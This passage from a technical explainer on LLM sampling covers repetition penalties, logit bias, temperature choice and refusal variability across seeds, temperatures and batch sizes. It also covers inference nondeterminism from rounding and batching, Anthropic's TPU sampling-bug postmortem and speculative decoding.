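*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) describes a deeper problem with the corrected repetition penalty. The penalty treats logits above and below zero differently, but training doesn't determine where zero falls among a model's logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

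Adding 10 to each logit in the lunch example makes them 12, 11, 10 and 9 and leaves the probabilities unchanged before any penalty. But a penalty of θ = 1.3 then lowers the logit of " soup" from 12 to 9.23, behind both " rice" and " eggs". Its probability becomes 10 per cent, compared with 53 per cent when the same penalty is applied to the original logits.

Hollows tested this on five models by adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in another, with greedy decoding. Without a penalty, the two runs were identical. With θ at 1.3, between 58 and 96 per cent of the tokens differed, mainly because an early difference changes the text that follows. With a presence penalty of 1, none of the 40,000 tokens per model differed.

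Models vary widely in where their logits fall relative to zero. The share of already used tokens with positive logits ranged from 17 per cent in GPT-2 to 95 per cent in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The success of a repetition penalty of 1.3 on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

One remedy is to convert the logits to log probabilities before applying the penalty, which amounts to raising the token's probability to the power θ. The probability of " soup" then falls from 64 to 61 per cent, even if a constant is added to all the logits. The Transformers library already does this in beam search, a method that follows several candidate texts at once, but not in ordinary sampling, so the same setting works differently in each. The converted penalty is also weaker. On six of the seven models that Hollows tested, no setting up to 10 suppressed repetition as strongly as the usual penalty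 does at 1.3.

### Text that has to repeat itself

A penalty lowers the logits of tokens that a format has to repeat, just as it lowers those of a phrase stuck in a loop. JSON needs quotation marks around every name and a comma between items, code needs the same indentation on line after line, and a table needs the same separator in every row.

Hollows derived the point at which a greedy reply goes wrong. Let z be the logit of the correct, already used token, and let g be its lead over a rival that hasn't appeared yet. If z is positive, the rival wins when

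g < z × (1 − 1/θ)

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the top token had a median logit of 24.8. With θ at 1.1, the right-hand side is about 2.3, so another token can replace the correct one if the correct one was less than about ten times as likely before the penalty. With θ at 1.3, it is 5.7, and another token can replace a closing bracket even if the bracket was 300 times as likely. On StarCoder2-7B, another code model, the formula predicted almost perfectly which tokens would change.

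The results with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fit this pattern. Hollows had it write JSON objects to match 200 real-world schemas, which describe the fields an object must have. Without a penalty, 97 per cent of the objects were valid. This fell to 95.5 per cent with a penalty of 1.1 and to 23 per cent with a penalty of 1.3. Most of the objects still valid at 1.3 came from schemas with no required fields, where the model had little punctuation to repeat.

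The damage was similar in vLLM, where 24 per cent of outputs were valid, and in llama.cpp, where 29 per cent were. llama.cpp's shorter default window of 64 tokens reduced the figure to 12 per cent, because the last 64 tokens of a long JSON object are mostly the punctuation that the model has to produce next.

Coding performance fell at a milder setting. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the same model solved 59 per cent without a penalty and 47 per cent with a penalty of 1.1. Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, uses 1.1 by default, so some users have this penalty without having chosen it.

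The frequency penalty can also cause this problem, although Hollows classes both it and the presence penalty as free of it. The frequency penalty grows each time a token appears. At a setting of 0.5, it lowers a comma's logit by 20 after 40 appearances, which is enough to overturn almost any lead. A long table or JSON file could easily contain 40 commas. Hollows's classification is plausible for a modest presence penalty, which lowers a token's logit by a fixed amount only once.

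The simplest way to protect structured text from penalties is to turn them off, which means setting the repetition penalty to 1 and the frequency and presence penalties to 0. *LZ Penalty* reports that recent leading chat models largely don't need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding.

### Logit bias and constrained decoding

Logit bias adds a number b, chosen by the caller, to the logit of a particular token:

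z′ = z + b

Adding a bias b to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by exp(b / T), if temperature T is applied afterwards. A bias of 1 on " eggs" raises its logit to 1, the same as " rice", and raises its probability from 9 to 21 per cent at temperature 1. A bias of minus infinity bans the token, which is how llama.cpp's option to ignore the end token works.

A bias applies to a single token ID rather than a whole word. The example in Debian's *llama-server* uses 15043, the ID of " Hello" with a leading space. If that token were banned, the model could still write "Hello" without the space or spell the word from smaller tokens. Banning a word reliably means finding every way the tokenizer's vocabulary can spell it, and the smaller tokens also occur in other words.

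Constrained decoding applies the same kind of ban, but works out which tokens to ban at every step. The caller supplies a grammar or a JSON schema, and the software finds the tokens that could legally come next and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. If only " eggs" and " cake" were legal in the lunch example, their probabilities would become 0.731 and 0.269. " eggs" would still be 2.7 times as likely as " cake", but their combined probability before the ban was only 12 per cent.

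Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a finished answer, but not its content. If the schema requires a date, the model will write one even if it would otherwise have written that it didn't know. Like token alignment, constrained decoding checks only the next token, not how likely the model is to complete the text sensibly from there.

Constrained decoding prevents some of the damage from penalties. If the grammar allows only one token, such as a colon after a field name, a penalty can't displace it. But when several tokens are allowed, a penalty can still change which one the model picks. After an item in a list, for example, both a comma and a closing bracket may be legal. If the comma has appeared many times and the bracket hasn't, the model may close the list early. The result is valid JSON with items missing, which a check of the format alone won't detect.

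## Choosing sampling settings: effects on accuracy, repetition and refusals

Before changing any sampling settings, a deployer needs to know which ones the server already uses.

### Finding the settings in force

For each sampling setting, vLLM uses the first value it finds in the request, the operator's launch options, the model's generation config and its own defaults, in that order. If the generation config sets top-k to 20 and a request sets only the temperature, the server still uses a top-k of 20. A library used by the application may also fill in a temperature the developer never set, and the server treats that value as part of the request.

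The starting values differ widely. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) gives those for Qwen3, and *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) gives the others.

| Where the value comes from | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Mistral's model cards for its instruct models | 0.15 |
| Generation config of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.6 |
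| Recommended settings for Qwen3 (with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20) | 0.6 |
| llama.cpp's own default | 0.8 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces | 1.0 |

If a request doesn't set the temperature, the same Llama model can run at 0.6 on one server and 0.8 on another. A developer who moves an application from OpenAI's service to Llama 3.1 8B and keeps sending a temperature of 1.0 overrides the value Meta chose.

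Default settings also affect published comparisons. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models, each with the default settings from its generation config or from vLLM. Most people run these models that way, but a difference between two models may then come partly from their settings.

A tester can measure the temperature from outside by sending the same prompt many times and counting the first token of each reply. If token i came up n_i times and token j came up n_j times, then

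T = (z_i − z_j) / ln(n_i / n_j)

The gap between the two logits equals the difference between the raw log probabilities that vLLM returns. In the lunch example, the logits of " soup" and " rice" differ by 1. If " soup" came up 530 times and " rice" 100 times, the temperature would be 1 / ln(5.3), or 0.6. The method works if the filters keep both tokens and no penalty or bias applies to them.

### Accuracy at different temperatures

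On some tasks, changing the temperature from 0 to 1 has little effect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared the two settings on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge, using four recent models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. The share of questions with a complete answer changed by at most 0.46 percentage points for any model.

*AlignCoder* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly small effects in a code completion system. The study varied the temperature between 0.6 and 0.85 and top-p between 0.7 and 0.95, and most changes moved the scores by less than 1 per cent. Five combinations had larger effects. In one, lowering top-p to 0.7 reduced exact matches by 2.4 per cent. This is weak evidence about code completion in general, because the settings applied only to draft completions that help the system search for relevant code, and a separate step wrote the final answer.

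Other models lose accuracy within this range. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. Four of them got steadily less accurate as the temperature rose if they answered without reasoning first. Accuracy fell most in ministral-3 14B, from 54 to 42 per cent. The other two, both Gemma 4 models, stayed level. The study links this to the design of newer models, whose makers recommend temperatures even above 1 for creative tasks.

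La Rosa tested how accuracy changes when temperature rises just above the usual defaults. Thirteen open models with up to about 12 billion parameters answered 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam. Each model answered every question three times at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with no filters. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10.

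The fragile models were three Llama 3 releases, Hermes 3 (which other developers trained from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen3.5 9B and OLMo 3 7B. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points and Hermes 3 lost 19, so later training makes a large difference even between models with the same base. A model's age doesn't reliably predict whether it is fragile, since Qwen3.5 came out in 2026 and the much older Mistral 7B v0.3 held up well.

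Nearly all the lost accuracy came from replies that reached the token limit or never stated an answer. In the fragile models, the share of such replies rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of wrong answers stayed level or fell. An operator could notice the problem by tracking how many replies have the length limit as their finish reason. A rise isn't conclusive, because a wordy model can also reach the limit with coherent text. OLMo 3 did so on 47 per cent of its MMLU-Pro replies at temperature 0.7, where the limit was 1,024 tokens. La Rosa had another model label a sample of replies, and it labelled every Llama 3.1 reply cut off at temperature 0.7 as coherent and every one cut off at 1.3 as broken text.

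Filters clearly improved accuracy only where a high temperature had reduced it. In the six stable models that La Rosa tested with filters, none of the four filters, which included top-k, top-p and min-p, clearly improved accuracy at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per task, the true gain could be as large as 9. In the fragile models, every filter improved accuracy at 1.3, and the best one brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Lowering the temperature would be a simpler way to restore accuracy, unless the application needs the extra randomness.

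### More attempts favour a higher temperature

Some applications ask for several answers and keep one that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)^K

Greedy decoding is a poor choice here, because apart from small technical variation it gives the same answer every time. Suppose a low temperature solves an easy question 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 1 per cent of the time, while a higher temperature solves them 60 and 10 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

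| Average over the two questions | Low temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| Twenty attempts | 59.1% | 93.9% |

With twenty attempts, both settings almost certainly solve the easy question, so only the hard one matters.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how often four models correctly answered coding, maths and multiple-choice questions at different temperatures. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding solved the question, the success rate fell steadily as the temperature rose. If greedy decoding failed, the success rate rose from zero to a single peak and then fell.

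A model's accuracy peaks at different temperatures for different questions, so a mixture of temperatures should beat any single one. Orly and colleagues found that the best possible mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10 per cent for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit the number of attempts. A temperature chosen with one attempt per question may therefore be too low for an application that makes twenty. Someone who can't tune the temperature can spread the attempts evenly over a sensible range, which did only slightly worse than a well-tuned value.

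### Why reasoning models need some randomness

Makers of reasoning models often warn against greedy decoding, mainly because it can make a model repeat itself in a loop. These models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a loop has many chances to start.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a competition for school pupils. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its replies, while the model that served as its teacher in training hardly ever did. The paper traces the loops to small errors that the smaller model repeats whenever it reaches a similar point in its reasoning.

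Suppose a model repeatedly reaches a point where it has a 60 per cent probability of checking its work again and a 40 per cent probability of moving on. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, so the model never moves on. With sampling at temperature 1, the probability that it is still checking after five passes is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. In practice, the probability of moving on falls with each repetition, as it did for GPT-2.

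Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer replies than their teacher model. This suggests that randomness breaks loops without correcting the errors that cause them.

Quantization can make looping worse. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compressed the weights of Qwen3-32B to 2 bits each and compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.6:

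| | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a loop | 28.8% | 18.0% |
| Replies that reached the token limit | 26.2% | 13.2% |
| Average length in tokens | 10,248 | 7,325 |
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 65.0% |

The higher temperature raised accuracy and cut the average length by more than a quarter. But the 8-billion-parameter version looped in almost every reply and scored 16 to 17 per cent at both settings.

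If a reasoning model repeats itself, the first thing to check is whether the application or server has set the temperature to 0. Adding a repetition penalty instead could damage any code or JSON in the answer.

### Variety and the dispute over min-p

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers somewhat more varied, but it doesn't make the model choose evenly among options. Gu and colleagues asked models to pick a number from 0 to 9 with equal probability and repeated the request 1,024 times. The models picked some numbers, such as 7, much more often than others. The researchers then varied temperature (from 0 to 2), top-p and top-k one at a time, and no setting produced an even spread. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the spread was still uneven, and the models often failed to give their number in the requested format.

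When OLMo 3 7B Think had to answer without reasoning, it gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 per cent and the digit 1 a probability of 0.02 per cent, making 3 about 3,500 times as likely. Doubling the temperature reduces this ratio to its square root, so 3 is still about 60 times as likely. The base model was much more even, giving every digit a probability between 6 and 14 per cent, so the later training probably caused most of the bias.

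An application that needs a fair choice, such as where to put the right answer in a multiple-choice quiz, should draw the random number in ordinary code and give it to the model. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a given random number into a suitable choice, even though they can't produce good random numbers themselves.

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p as a better trade-off between variety and quality. They reported that it kept text coherent at high temperatures, improved accuracy on GSM8K and did better than top-p in human ratings. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) examined their data and disputed these claims. The original paper had omitted the human ratings for sampling without a filter, a third of all the scores, without explaining why. Nguyen and colleagues later added the missing scores to a table but didn't revise their conclusions to match.

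The other objection concerns tuning. If two methods are equally good, the one tested with twenty settings will tend to have a higher best score than the one tested with five. According to La Rosa's summary, min-p's benchmark gains were indistinguishable from those of other samplers once the reanalysis used the same number of settings for each.

La Rosa's experiment helps explain the disagreement. The reported gains came from temperatures of 1.5 to 3, where any filter can stop a model from writing nonsense. Min-p is therefore a reasonable choice at high temperatures, but there is no good evidence that it beats a well-tuned alternative. At ordinary temperatures, a stable model gains little from any of these filters.

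### Refusals across settings and seeds

Sampling can also change whether a model refuses a request. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that start the sequence of random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label across the 20 replies.

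This table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. Across all temperatures, 24.9 per cent of requests changed label on average, but only 11.4 per cent did when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal. The judge occasionally gave different labels to identical replies, which caused at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0. Some of the others probably occurred because replies vary even with greedy decoding.

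Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89 per cent of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, compared with 22 per cent of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models' responses seem to vary most when it is unclear whether the request is harmful.

A higher temperature made decisions less predictable but didn't make the models more compliant on average. The compliance rate was lowest (3.0 per cent) at temperature 1.0, though Larsen warns that this may reflect less coherent replies rather than better refusals.

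In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested one version of OLMo 3 7B at higher temperatures, keeping top-p at 0.9. They used two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. A general-purpose model judged whether each answer was unsafe. SORRY-Bench also has its own judge, which scores how often a model complies with the requests.

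| Temperature | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Requests fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 12.2% |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| 1.3 | 8.3% | 14.1% | 5.7% |
| 1.6 | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

The unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench barely changes up to temperature 1.0. A second greedy run of the same model gave 3.0 per cent instead of 3.9, so differences of that size are within run-to-run variation. At temperature 1.3, the unsafe rate more than doubles on both sets.

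A tester reading the last column would get the opposite impression, because it falls to zero at 1.6. Latif and colleagues attribute this to broken text, which doesn't fulfil any request, harmful or not. A fall in harmful answers is an improvement only if the model still answers ordinary questions properly at the same setting.

In both studies the average changed little up to temperature 1.0. Larsen's results show that the average can stay steady even when decisions on individual requests are unstable, because a request the model starts to refuse can offset another it starts to answer.

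### Why one reply per request is not enough

Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 10 per cent of the time. A tester who tries it once will see a refusal with probability 0.9 and may record the model as safe. If the replies are independent and the model complies with probability p, the probability of seeing only refusals in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

If a model complies with a request 10 per cent of the time, the chance that it refuses in all of twenty trials is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. A tester needs 29 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it comply at least once, and 299 if it complies only 1 per cent of the time. Twenty refusals in a row are consistent with a compliance rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

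A benchmark with hundreds of requests partly solves this problem, because lucky and unlucky draws tend to cancel, so one reply per request is enough to estimate the average compliance rate. But one reply per request isn't enough to show how the failures are spread. A model that always complies with a tenth of the requests would score about 10 per cent, and so would a model that complies with every request a tenth of the time. With twenty replies per request, the first model would still comply with only a tenth of the requests, while the second would comply at least once with about 88 per cent of them. Fixing the first model means finding the few topics where it fails, whereas the second can fail on any request.

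Larsen measured how often a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five replies at the same temperature. The figure was 98.7 per cent at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at 1.0. With three replies, the figures were 99.7 and 94.8 per cent. The true reliability is probably a little lower, because the tested replies were among the five that set the majority.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared three replies per request with a hundred, using 90 requests at temperature 0. With three replies, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With a hundred, gpt-oss-20b failed 7.8 per cent of the time and Gemma 19.5 per cent, about 2.5 times as often.

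The extra replies can't explain all of this, since the average of three replies estimates the same quantity as the average of a hundred. Applying the short test's scoring rule to the long test's labels gives Gemma about 0.88, well below 0.978, so something else about the scoring or the runs must have differed. The comparison also depends on the definition of failure. Broadwater included incoherent text, which made up most of gpt-oss-20b's failures. If only harmful replies are counted, Gemma failed about four times as often as gpt-oss-20b (5.4 per cent against 1.3 per cent).

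That definition may also explain why gpt-oss-20b's failure rate fell from about 8 to 3 per cent when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little. Most of its failures at 0 were incoherent, and the higher temperature may have produced less incoherent text, as it does in other reasoning models.

In Broadwater's data, the estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 replies per request. That many makes sense for requests where a failure would be serious. For a broad survey, it is usually better to spread the same total number of replies over more requests, with a few replies each.

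### A procedure for choosing settings

1. Find the settings in force, then write the important ones into every request so that a new server or model file can't change them unnoticed.
2. Start from the maker's recommended values for the mode the application will use. A model may need different settings with reasoning on and off.
3. Collect test questions from the application's real work, and set the length limit and the number of attempts as they will be in use.
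4. Change one setting at a time. For temperature, a first sweep might cover 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, plus 1.3 to see how close the model is to breaking down. Keep the maker's values for everything else.
5. Run each setting several times on the same questions. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 80 per cent, chance alone gives a score a standard error of 2.8 points, so a gap of one or two points between single runs means little. Repeating the runs reduces the noise from random draws, but only more questions reduce the noise from the choice of questions.
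6. Record how many replies loop, reach the length limit or contain no usable answer. These often reveal the cause of a change in accuracy.
7. Measure refusals at every setting that remains in contention, with several replies per request. Include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look ideal. Read some of the replies at each setting, since an automatic judge may mistake broken text for a refusal.
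8. Test the winner against the maker's values on fresh questions. The best of many settings owes part of its lead to luck, and if the lead disappears, the maker's values are the safer choice.

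## Why the same settings can give different answers

An application can fix every sampling setting and still get different replies to the same request. This can happen even with greedy decoding, where the software always picks the token with the largest logit. The logits can vary slightly between runs even with the same weights and prompt, occasionally by enough to change a token.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

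Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, has a more extreme example. Eight numbers whose exact sum is zero gave 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

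A language model calculates each intermediate number by adding thousands of products, often in a 16-bit format called BF16. Between 16 and 32, where many logits fall, BF16 can only represent multiples of 0.125. If two tokens' logits differ by 0.125 and every other token has negligible probability, the two tokens' probabilities are 53 and 47 per cent. A single rounding step can then produce a tie or reverse their order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that such errors affect 32-bit calculations less.

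At most steps, the most likely token is well ahead of the next, so rounding rarely changes which one is chosen. But a long reply has many steps, and after one token changes, the model continues from different text.

### How server load changes the sums

A server saves time by processing many requests together in a batch. Each step of the calculation runs on a GPU as a program called a kernel, which divides the work among the chip's cores. A large batch has enough work for every core to compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and combine the results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

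The same request can get different replies because the number of other people using the server varies, which changes the batch size. Their text doesn't enter the calculation for anyone else's request. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same replies. A popular alternative explanation is that a GPU's cores work at the same time, so the order of the additions depends on which core happens to finish first. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this because the kernels that run a language model don't normally work that way. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time.

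To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0, with replies of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. At token 103, which comes after Feynman's date of birth, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so nearly all the variety arose after token 103.

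Scores can change as well as wording. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources*, in which Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, varied by up to 9 per cent, and output length by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' outputs diverged on almost every problem within about 100 tokens. One model's small lead over another on such a test could therefore come from the hardware.

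### Fixing the order of the additions

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the kernels batch-invariant, so they add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the company divided the work the same way for every batch, which reduced the speed by about 20 per cent.

Attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens, was harder to make batch-invariant because sums over long texts must be split to run quickly. A kernel normally splits the tokens evenly into as many parts as will keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part instead. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

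With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, an overhead of about 62 per cent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34 per cent for SGLang's own version.

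vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode too, which an operator turns on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` before starting the server. vLLM's *batch invariance* lists support for many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. But the guarantee doesn't extend from one type of GPU to another, so moving a model to new hardware can still change its replies. Nor does the mode make replies more accurate. It makes the server return the same one of several possible replies each time.

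### Refusals at different batch sizes

A near tie between refusing and complying may be harmful, unlike one between two ways of phrasing Feynman's birthplace. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested for this risk by sending the same prompts at different batch sizes with greedy decoding. The prompts included safety prompts, such as harmful requests, and ordinary questions that test capability. An automatic scorer labelled every reply.

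In the first experiment, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, changing the batch conditions changed 0.51 per cent of the safety labels and 0.14 per cent of the capability labels. These figures don't show on their own that batching particularly disturbs refusals, because many of the suspected changes were scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 of them and found that only 17 were real. In some of the others, for example, a model had refused both times but in different words. This check reduced the estimated rate to about 0.16 per cent, which is approximate because one person did all the checking.

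A larger experiment with 15 models found no general bias against safety. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, and the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. The best predictor of unstable refusals was how often a model's text changed at all, and an operator can check this without labelling anything.

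Kadadekar also varied which other requests shared the batch. This had no detectable overall effect, but the test could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 replies that switched between refusing and complying, 28 switched to the unsafe side, the opposite of the pattern in the 15-model experiment. But 31 replies are too few to establish a direction, particularly since Kadadekar could confirm in only 22 per cent of cases that the requests had run together.

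The clearest result came from retesting 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first experiment. In ordinary vLLM, 22 of the labels changed again. In batch-invariant mode, no labels changed and the replies were identical word for word. For these small models on this hardware, batch-dependent arithmetic therefore caused the changes. Operators who worry about refusals should test at the batch sizes their service uses, but Larsen found that temperature and seed matter far more.

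### Safety grades that change between runs

Safety tests often use a second language model to grade the replies, and its settings matter as much as those of the model under test. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool called its grading model without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider's default temperature of 1.0 applied. On borderline items, the verdict flipped between pass and fail across identical runs. Over 20 runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50 per cent.

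Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation in answers but didn't remove it. In Tamba's 690 calls to models from two providers, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still received different verdicts, even with top-k set to 1, which leaves the sampler only one token to choose from.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found much the same with two OpenAI models as graders:

| Grading model | Verdicts that flipped at temperature 1 | At temperature 0 |
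|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions. The study suggests rounding and batching as possible causes. This is plausible, but outsiders can't inspect the provider's servers to confirm it.

A grader can give the same verdict on every run and still be unreliable. If it gives "pass" a probability of 55 per cent and "fail" 45, greedy decoding will return a pass nearly every time. Repeating the grading at a higher temperature would reveal how close the decision was. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report, alongside the scores, how often a grader's verdict changes when the grading is repeated.

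Many newer models don't let testers control the temperature, so testers have to run the same prompt repeatedly. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of the 205 models in its catalogue offer no control over temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 family rejects the setting, and Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward either reject it or accept it and ignore it. Ignoring the setting is worse for testers, because the request succeeds and the log records a temperature of 0 that was never applied.

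### How Claude lost its most probable token

Rounding can affect more than near ties. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes several server faults that lowered the quality of Claude's replies in August and September 2025. One of them began with inconsistent rounding inside the code that picks tokens.

Claude runs on several kinds of hardware, including Google's TPU chips. Anthropic normally applies top-p with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, which requires knowing which tokens are the most probable. A model is too large for one chip, so the probabilities for the next token are spread over many chips, which have to exchange data to sort the tokens.

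In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the chip's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers. To save time, the compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, converted some operations to 32 bits and left others at 16. Operations that should have found the same highest probability then produced different results.

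As a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.702, which rounds to 0.7031 in BF16. If one operation records 0.7031 as the highest probability and another then checks which tokens' unrounded probabilities reach it, the top token fails the check and can be removed.

Anthropic added a workaround for temperature 0. In August 2025, its engineers traced the error to the mixed precision and rewrote the sampling code. The rewrite went live on 25 or 26 August (the company gives both dates). The engineers also removed the workaround, because the rewrite dealt with the apparent root cause.

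The workaround had been hiding another fault. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the servers used an approximate top-k operation, which saves time by allowing mistakes among the least probable candidates. Because of a compiler bug, this operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and lost the most probable token. It failed only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed could also depend on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

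Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change for that model too. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than it once had, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. Because exact top-k can include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, Anthropic warned that a few users might need to adjust their top-p.

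Anthropic's tests had missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so a benchmark answer could still come out right. The evaluations were also noisy, which made a modest drop hard to distinguish from chance. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. Other faults were active at the same time and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

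One of those other faults also affected token choice, but at an earlier step. A misconfiguration on the TPU servers, introduced on 25 August, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed that change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters. (The remaining fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts.)

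### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding is a far more common shortcut for speed than approximate top-k, and it can be exact. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* and made Google's T5-XXL two to three times faster. It is now standard in large services. *DeepSeek's DSpark Gains Velocity* reports that one such method speeds up DeepSeek's production models by more than 50 per cent.

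The method uses a small, fast draft model to propose several tokens. The main model then checks them all in one run, which takes about as long as generating a single token because the hardware spends most of its time reading the weights from memory. The server keeps the proposed tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces the rejected token, and starts another round. If it accepts them all, it gets one extra token from the same run.

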